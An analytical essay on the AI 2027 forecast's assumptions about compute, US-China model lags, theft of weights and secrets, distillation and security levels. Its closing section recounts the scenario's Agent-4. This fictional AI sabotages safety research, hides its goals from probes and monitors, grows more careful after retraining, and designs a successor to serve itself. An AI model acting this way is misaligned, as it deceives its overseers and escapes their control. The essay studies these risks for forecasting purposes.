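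If research speed depends on raw compute, China's DeepCent can run half as many experiments as OpenBrain. If it depends on frontier-scale experiments, DeepCent could run just as many by using models half the size, though the results might not hold for larger ones. Its disadvantage would then be more in the size of its models than in the pace of its research.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do so. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)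 notes that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

A related debate concerns how quickly research gets harder. This is measured by r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress after full automation accelerates only if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Progress accelerates faster in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 to 50 between March and September. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply an r of about 4. They defend this higher value by arguing that most estimates measure how much less compute new methods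 need to match old levels of performance, and so miss abilities that old methods might never reach with any amount of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already improving itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that for that to happen, each additional point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains, but it appears to be rising.

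Another objection applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only part of it. On this view, if AI can't accelerate a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't become more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments. An AI that picked experiments twice as informative would double progress even if each one took as long as before. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the forecast's authors adds that a "superhuman AI researcher" must by definition handle everything that researchers and engineers now do to improve AI's research abilities, so fewer slow human tasks would remain.

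This reply makes high multipliers more plausible, but it weakens the case that chips decide the race. If experiments are a hard bottleneck, the side with more compute keeps its advantage almost regardless of how good the other side's AI is, but progress soon reaches a ceiling. In the example where 1,000 times the labor gives a 25-fold speed-up and σ is 0.5, even unlimited labor would give less than a 26-fold speed-up. OpenBrain reaches 50-fold in September and 2,000-fold by the end of the year, so its AI must be getting much more out of each experiment. A country with fewer chips and an equally good model could also get more out of each experiment.

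### The newer takeoff models

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the original timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single model. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, so the correction may have been too large.

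The new model treats compute more explicitly. It gives fixed shares of a developer's compute to training, experiments and automated coders, and lets AI take over more coding tasks as it improves. It builds on older work described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), including Tom Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both calculate research inputs from the percentage of tasks AI can do, the compute available for experiments and the compute for running AI workers.

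METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether the AI Futures Model needs so much detail. It derives research output from compute and labor with far fewer parameters, and finds that the AI Futures Model's conclusions hold up fairly well. The assumptions that delay automation the most are that software improvements quickly get harder to find and that AI takes over research tasks slowly. The other parameters have modest effects.

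None of these models is based on good data about how far labor can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure this by randomly varying how many researchers and how much compute each team gets. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

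## Whether more compute has meant better models

The United States has five to seven times as much compute as China, but its best models are only months ahead. In *AI 2027*, Chinese models trail by about six months in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project expected a lag of three to six months through 2028. Recent measurements of the lag range from two to ten months, depending mostly on which tasks the testers chose.

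### Measured lags

Most testers measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for how far Chinese models trail American ones because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models using METR's data on the length of tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, open ones are 4.4 months behind.

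The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimates models' abilities with a method from exam design. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes the model succeeds with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)), and chooses the values that best fit the results. CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, using tests of hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July.

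Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, publishes an Intelligence Index. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* converts scores on that index into lags. The index's tests change between versions, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the company's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

| Method | Model | Comparable to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
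| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | Open-weight average since January 2026 | Leading closed models | 4 months |
| Mozilla, task length | Open-weight models | Leading closed models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Intelligence Index | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
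| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag is therefore smallest at release and grows until a better open model appears. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out around late July. If no better open model appeared before November, the lag would have reached about 195 days by then and averaged almost five months over that period.

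These comparisons omit Alibaba's Qwen4-Max because Alibaba launched it in mid-November without releasing its weights. Alibaba claims the model rivals those from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). If so, open-weight comparisons now make China look further behind than it is, and they will do so more often if other Chinese companies also keep their best models closed. However, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying.

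### Why the results differ

On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. On benchmarks CAISI had committed to before seeing any results, it was eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a high-school mathematics contest, but on PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's 78%. GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench, although its developer, Z.ai, had ranked its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

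*How far behind are open models?* also found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare models for public questions, sometimes by accident if the answers end up in the training data.

Old benchmarks can also fail to show a lag. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once a standard test, contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Once both countries' models score near that limit, the test can't show which are better. SemiAnalysis therefore compares open and closed models using different benchmarks for different eras.

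Narrow tests can mislead in either direction. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, after it overtook Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps). A few days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. The strongest American models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models.

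A model that does poorly at hacking may still be good at AI research. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the new Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI gives hacking the same weight as mathematics or science, so its method could overstate how far behind such a model is in other work. CAISI's two lag estimates are also not quite comparable, because the published results for GLM-5.2 don't include the abstract-reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. This difference may explain some of the apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six.

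Unfamiliar software tasks are probably the most relevant to a race to automate AI research, which is a reason to prefer CAISI's longer lag estimates to the two or three months from Artificial Analysis. The scenario's six-month lag for mid-2026 looks about right for public models.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

OpenBrain does its research with models it hasn't released, so the lag that matters in *AI 2027* is the one behind those. In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that allow a rough estimate of the difference. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed the results of three unreleased models in an article on how to pace AI development. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the article, gives their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index:

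| Month in 2026 | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5: 169.9 | None disclosed |
| August | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 186.3 |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, the date of its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though 机器之心 dates the release to September. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one, nearly as large a lead as the 8 points that closed models have over open-weight ones on average. Released models improved by about 1.9 points a month between June and November, and at that rate a 6.9-point lead equals three and a half months of progress. Unreleased models improved by 3.5 points a month, which would make the lead two months.

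Adding two to four months to Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag puts it five to seven months behind the best model inside Anthropic. Adding the same amount to CAISI's figure of six to eight months for earlier Chinese models gives eight to twelve months, well outside the AI Futures Project's range. Both totals assume that Chinese companies have no better unreleased models, which is unlikely. But these companies probably have less reason to hold a finished model back, because several of them win users by publishing weights.

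### Similar models from fewer chips

By Raschka's measure, the lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 and 64 days for the two leading Kimi models of 2026 at release. If compute determined research speed and developers learned nothing from each other, the lag should keep growing. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project put DeepSeek at barely 1%. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that ten times the experiment compute makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress and both companies' compute grows at the same rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would progress 70% as fast overall and fall about 3.6 months further behind each year.

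Chinese developers must therefore be getting a good deal of their progress from sources other than compute. Some comes from published research, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of it to capabilities extracted from American models.

*Chinese AI Will Match America's*, a 2025 ChinaTalk essay by Heim, offers another reason why fewer chips need not mean worse models. Heim, who led compute research at the policy institute RAND, compares AI compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make a flagship product as good as that of a competitor with ten, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and can't try as many new designs. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so China can match those models with far less compute overall.

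Heim thinks the compute shortage limits China in three other ways. China can run fewer copies of its models, which Heim likens to having fewer "virtual employees". It can also test fewer research ideas and support fewer competing developers. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could put ten times as many AI workers into drug discovery, logistics or AI research.

Later evidence supports parts of this. Heim expected China to match American models within the year, but in November 2025 CAISI found that the best Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, still trailed. The commercial gap is much wider than the gap in models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue exaggerates the difference in use, because Chinese models often cost less and open weights let foreign customers run them on their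 own chips. The House committee found that such models are already widely used across the American economy.

The prediction about variety has been the least accurate. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have released models near the top of the Chinese field, and CAISI saw a growing number of Chinese developers at that level in late 2025. China has spread its limited compute across many companies, which gives it variety but leaves each company with less compute.

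A lead in deployment can also improve the models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests closed developers may pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. These developers also earn more money to invest in the next model.

In *AI 2027*, most deployment happens inside the company. Dean projects that by the end of 2027 the leading developer will use only 13% of its compute to serve customers and nearly all the rest to build better models. The advantage that Heim expected to appear across the economy would then appear as faster research, even if both sides started with equally good models. Its size would depend on how much compute each project has, and OpenBrain has only twice as much as DeepCent, not ten times as much. Keeping models internal would also make it harder for a follower to copy their outputs. The short lags between public models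 in 2025 and 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to a race between secret projects.

### Algorithms and the compute that finds them

More training compute has not reliably produced a better model. GPT-4.5, probably one of the largest training runs of its time, predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, compared with 149 for o3. OpenAI had put o3 through much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were equally good at predicting text, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5 as Anthropic improved this later stage.

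Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

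A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses little compute by the standards of either country. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at 40% of that rate, about 32,000 H100s would finish the run in three months. That many H100s would be less than 2% of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. The 37,500 H100e that Tencent agreed to rent through a Japanese provider would be enough for such a run.

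In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov noted that even if most Claude models took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the largest may have taken more. But even five times that amount would use only 9% of China's domestic compute for three months. Heim had expected export controls to hurt China more as training runs grew, but Anthropic's runs have evidently not grown as fast as many people assumed.

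Kaplan's statement weakens the link between capability and the size of a single training run, but Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, nearly 40 times as many as a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use.

Other evidence also suggests that experiment compute matters. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, though METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas. Allowing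 for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. The estimate uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone raises progress by 37%. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess at the compute exponent implies 32%. Neither exponent is based on good data, but both give experiment compute a substantial role.

Separating algorithms from compute is also harder than Kaplan's statement suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A developer with few chips may never discover such a method, or may gain less from it. The effect of better data also has to be separated out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public methods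 and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that improvements in data had made training 12 times as efficient, and improvements in the models 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the proportions at the frontier could be very different.

If Kaplan is right, *AI 2027* attributes too little of normal progress to algorithms when it puts their share at half. If the true share were 80%, algorithmic progress multipliers of 25 and 10 would make OpenBrain progress 20 times as fast as normal instead of 13, and DeepCent 8 times instead of 5.5. The scenario's events would happen sooner, but DeepCent would still move at about 40% of OpenBrain's pace.

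The larger effect is that a follower needs fewer chips. OpenBrain's experiments to find out which methods work require far more chips than any single training run does. A Chinese developer that learned those methods could skip most of the experiments and train a comparable model with chips it already has.

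## What stolen weights and secrets change

A follower with fewer chips can catch up by stealing what the leader's chips have produced. If it steals a model's weights, it doesn't have to repeat the training run or the experiments that led to it, so its capability lag shrinks as soon as it gets the model working. But it still has to run the model on its own hardware and do its own research to build the next one.

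### The theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, China's intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights in mid-2026, when DeepCent is about six months behind. They already steal algorithmic secrets regularly. The weights are a file of several terabytes on a closely guarded server, and the agencies expect to get only one chance at them, so China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, compared with a doubling from the latest Agent-1.

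The theft saves DeepCent a lot of computing. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's new data centers can train a model with 10²⁸ operations. The 2.2 million H100e at Tianwan in February would need about four months for a run of that size, if they ran at 40% of their peak speed and did nothing else.

By August DeepCent has deployed Agent-2 and trained it further. A spy has also told China how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. DeepCent is still two months behind and progressing at half OpenBrain's pace. That month the White House tightens export controls on chips and has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped, which exposes the spy. From then on DeepCent has to train its own models.

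*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, gives both companies' progress multipliers (how many times faster AI makes their algorithmic research) at several dates. The lag in the table is how much earlier OpenBrain had DeepCent's multiplier for that date, assuming steady percentage growth between dates. The last row assumes the scenario's "race" ending.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Implied lag |
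|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 7 months |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1 month |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.3 months |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 1.7 months |

The theft cuts the lag by about seven months, but the lag then more than doubles between April and August. It shrinks a little by December, but only because everything is happening faster. By then OpenBrain's multiplier is five times DeepCent's, up from 2.5 times in August. Chips are only part of the reason, since Dean expects American cyberattacks to be slowing DeepCent by 40% at that point.

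If DeepCent had stolen nothing and stayed eight months behind, its multiplier in August would have been about 2, not 10. The stolen weights and secrets therefore made its AI about five times as useful for research. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, doubling its compute to match OpenBrain's would have made its research only about 1.65 times as fast.

### One theft against twice the chips

Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and has twice as much compute. If B steals A's best model, the lag drops to zero and both companies use the same AI, but A's extra chips make its algorithmic progress 1.65 times as fast as B's.

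If the model triples A's algorithmic progress, and half of normal progress comes from growth in compute, A advances at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2 times the normal rate. B advances at 0.5 × (3 ÷ 1.65) + 0.5, or about 1.4 times. B moves at 70% of A's pace and falls another 0.3 months behind every month. In practice, A would also get the next model first, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3, so B might move at only half of A's pace.

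| Months after the theft | B's lag at 70% of A's pace | B's lag at half of A's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 months | 1 month |
| 6 | 1.8 months | 3 months |
| 12 | 3.5 months | 6 months |
| 20 | 5.9 months | 10 months |

A twofold compute advantage thus takes 12 to 20 months to offset the theft. If AI needed another five years to automate research, a single early theft would hardly matter, and the lead would depend on who had more chips. In *AI 2027*, only eight months pass between the theft and the committee's decision about Agent-4, which is too short for OpenBrain to regain its old lead through its extra compute.

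DeepCent still falls behind quickly in research after the theft. With the multipliers above, OpenBrain makes about 50 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress between April and August and DeepCent makes about 26, so the gap grows by about two years of human research in four months.

### Security levels and forecast dates

China can steal Agent-2 because OpenBrain's security is too weak to stop a government. Dean measures security on a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a company could withstand.

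| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers without a specific target | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

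Dean applies the scale separately to weights and to algorithmic secrets. A company reaches a level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, it has to keep the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most useful kilobytes its researchers produced in the past month. This is much harder, because a kilobyte is a few paragraphs, which an employee can memorize. Dean says the weights are around a million times as much data, but 2 terabytes, the amount given for weights, is two billion times as much as a kilobyte.

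| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent's level for weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent's level for secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenBrain staff who know recent secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
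| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

DeepCent starts with almost no security because leading Chinese developers publish their models and a company that is behind has little worth stealing. Its security overtakes OpenBrain's in 2027 because its researchers work at one isolated site and its leaders fear American sabotage. OpenBrain catches up by having AI do most of the research, so fewer people need to know its secrets.

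Dean guesses the number of insiders, starting from 0.5% of the staff with access and peaking at 1% in 2026. The 0.5% is roughly the proportion of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. The insiders leak because they are spies or because someone has coerced them.

Two small polls of people at AI security workshops support parts of the forecast. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's weights before 2030, and only two disagreed. Seventeen thought no company would reach level 5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that a whole AI project could reach that level in under six months, even if the government made it the top defense priority and spent over $100 billion. In January 2025, a group of about ten estimated the chance that at least one of 200 carefully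 selected researchers would be a spy or coerced. They put it at 51% for an American government project and 32% for a Chinese one.

People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than other security professionals do. But Dean is more optimistic about defense than the January group, which gave a 41.5% chance that a cluster like Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project, would meet level 5 before 2028. Dean has OpenBrain reach that level for weights by the end of 2027 because the scenario assumes faster AI progress and more government involvement.

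The forecast for secrets looks even more optimistic. OpenBrain goes from security level 3 to level 5 between August and December 2027, although Dean's text puts the last step in 2028. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to secrets after consulting 20 experts. They concluded that levels 4 and 5 could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this, they found, might take years to prepare. OpenBrain would have superhuman AI to help, but that would not necessarily speed up construction or background checks.

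Outsiders can't easily check how secure companies are now. Dean thought in December 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weights and that Google might be at level 3. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that the companies' levels are not public. Anthropic came close to stating its level in May 2025, when it adopted its own standard, ASL-3. That standard would be nearest to RAND's level 3, because it aims to stop criminal groups but not governments that specifically target the company.

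Level 5 is further away. The first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in May 2026, only 19 months before OpenBrain meets that level in the forecast.

### Why China steals only one model

Some readers found it naive to assume that China could steal Agent-2 but not Agent-3 or Agent-4. AI 2027 treats this as a toss-up. It includes only one theft because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another much harder, and because China, by then only two or three months behind, had less to gain.

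Timing strengthens the first reason. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its data centers' fast outside connections, so copying Agent-3, which is about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months. A follower two months behind would gain nothing from the copy, because it would have its own equivalent model before the copy finished.

The second reason is weaker because, although a second theft would save China fewer months, each month would be worth more by then. Agent-2 roughly doubled DeepCent's multiplier, from 1.5 to 3. Having OpenBrain's best model in August would have raised the multiplier from 10 to 25.

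The delay also depends on model size. Dean expects better algorithms to shrink the leading model to 5 terabytes by December 2027. At the same transfer rate, copying it would take about a month and a half. That is less than DeepCent's lag, so theft would be worthwhile again. A researcher who commented on the scenario before its release now thinks China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, partly because companies have been moving toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning. If that is right, *AI 2027* overstates China's lag in late 2027, even if its estimate of China's chips is correct.

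### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything, by training its own model on the other model's outputs. This is called distillation. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors do it without permission, and their reports suggest Chinese developers have done so on a huge scale.

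According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

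Later counts were higher. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a count of over 151 million for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The May to July count is more than nine times the total for the three companies in February.

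In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

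The evidence for "core" is mixed. The agencies list a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two came out months after R1's release in January 2025, so they can only have contributed to later versions. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total Anthropic reported in February, though DeepSeek may have taken much more from other companies.

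The agencies allege that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 at front-end coding but did badly at hacking. One would expect this result if distillation passed on the skills the copier targeted and little else, but Moonshot's own research could also have produced it.

Chinese commentators reject the accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls them a "kick away the ladder" tactic and says the whole industry uses distillation. Tian is right that the method is common, but this does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. The accusers also have their own interests, since Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls. Martindale (2026), in *US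 frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Martindale adds that direct copying may be simple to stop, but that developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to prevent.

Anthropic is only partly right to argue that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because copying at scale takes advanced chips. A Chinese developer needs chips to train on an American model's outputs, but the American company's chips produce those outputs. Distillation therefore lets the developer use some American compute for the price of a subscription, and no count of China's chips includes that compute.

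Distillation would not replace the theft in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself. OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 in July 2027, but by August DeepCent's AI already speeds up research as much as OpenBrain's did in June. Distillation also works less well when the copier's own base model is much weaker. A thief needs the weights if most of a model's ability comes from its initial training on text, but outputs could transfer much of the value if most of it comes from reinforcement learning. The security forecast leaves this possibility out. Including it would make a moderate difference, mainly in the months before OpenBrain locks down its secrets.

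### Whether secrets matter more than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some secrets are worth more than any single model. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a better training method improves every model it builds afterwards, if it has the chips, data and engineers to use the method. In the scenario, Russia also steals secrets from American AI companies, but it has no notable AGI project and gains little from the theft.

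By one estimate, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with half its rival's training compute could build an equally good model if its algorithms were eight months ahead. Stealing six months' worth of algorithmic progress would be like having 1.7 times as many chips for training.

Weights also look less valuable than they are in the story when judged by the size of real training runs. The chips at Tianwan in February 2027 would need four months for a run of 10²⁸ operations, but they could finish one of 10²⁶, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, in less than a day and a half. A thief that already knew how to build one of those models would save very little time by stealing its weights.

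A spy can also keep sending secrets, whereas stolen weights are out of date within months. These secrets let a follower skip many of the experiments it lacks the chips to run, which directly offsets the leader's compute advantage. This may be part of the reason DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain in August with half as many chips.

Weights become important again once the model can do AI research. Stealing Agent-2 gives DeepCent both a finished product and a supply of AI researchers that can discover new methods. Until then, secrets are probably the better target, and they are certainly easier to steal.

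In the best-known prosecution, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese technology companies, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had spent about a year copying confidential files on Google's AI chips and data centers. One conviction can't confirm Dean's estimate that 0.5–1% of staff with access are leaking, but it shows that a single employee can take valuable secrets from one of the best-protected companies for months before anyone notices.

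## How the size of the lead decides between slowing down and racing

In *AI 2027*, an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials has to decide what to do about Agent-4 in October 2027. The scenario's two endings show what a two-month lead over DeepCent makes possible.

### The case against Agent-4

Adding random noise improves Agent-4's work on some safety tasks but not on most other tasks, as would be expected if it were sabotaging safety research in particular. Probes of its internal activity also detect copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. In OpenBrain's experiments with deliberately disloyal models, the company's training methods could neither remove nor reveal the models' goals.

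The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive because odd results are common in AI work, the probes often raise false alarms, and the experiments show only that Agent-4 could be disloyal without anyone noticing.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if that successor is less capable. The team tells the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Other researchers and executives call the evidence inconclusive. Some think even a disloyal Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data center with Agent-3 watching it. That argument is weak because Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and is much smarter than its monitors.

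The stronger argument from opponents of a pause is that it would give up the American lead over DeepCent unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's CEO suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

### The race ending

In this ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little and the warning signs disappear, but only because Agent-4 has become more careful. By November, it has designed Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

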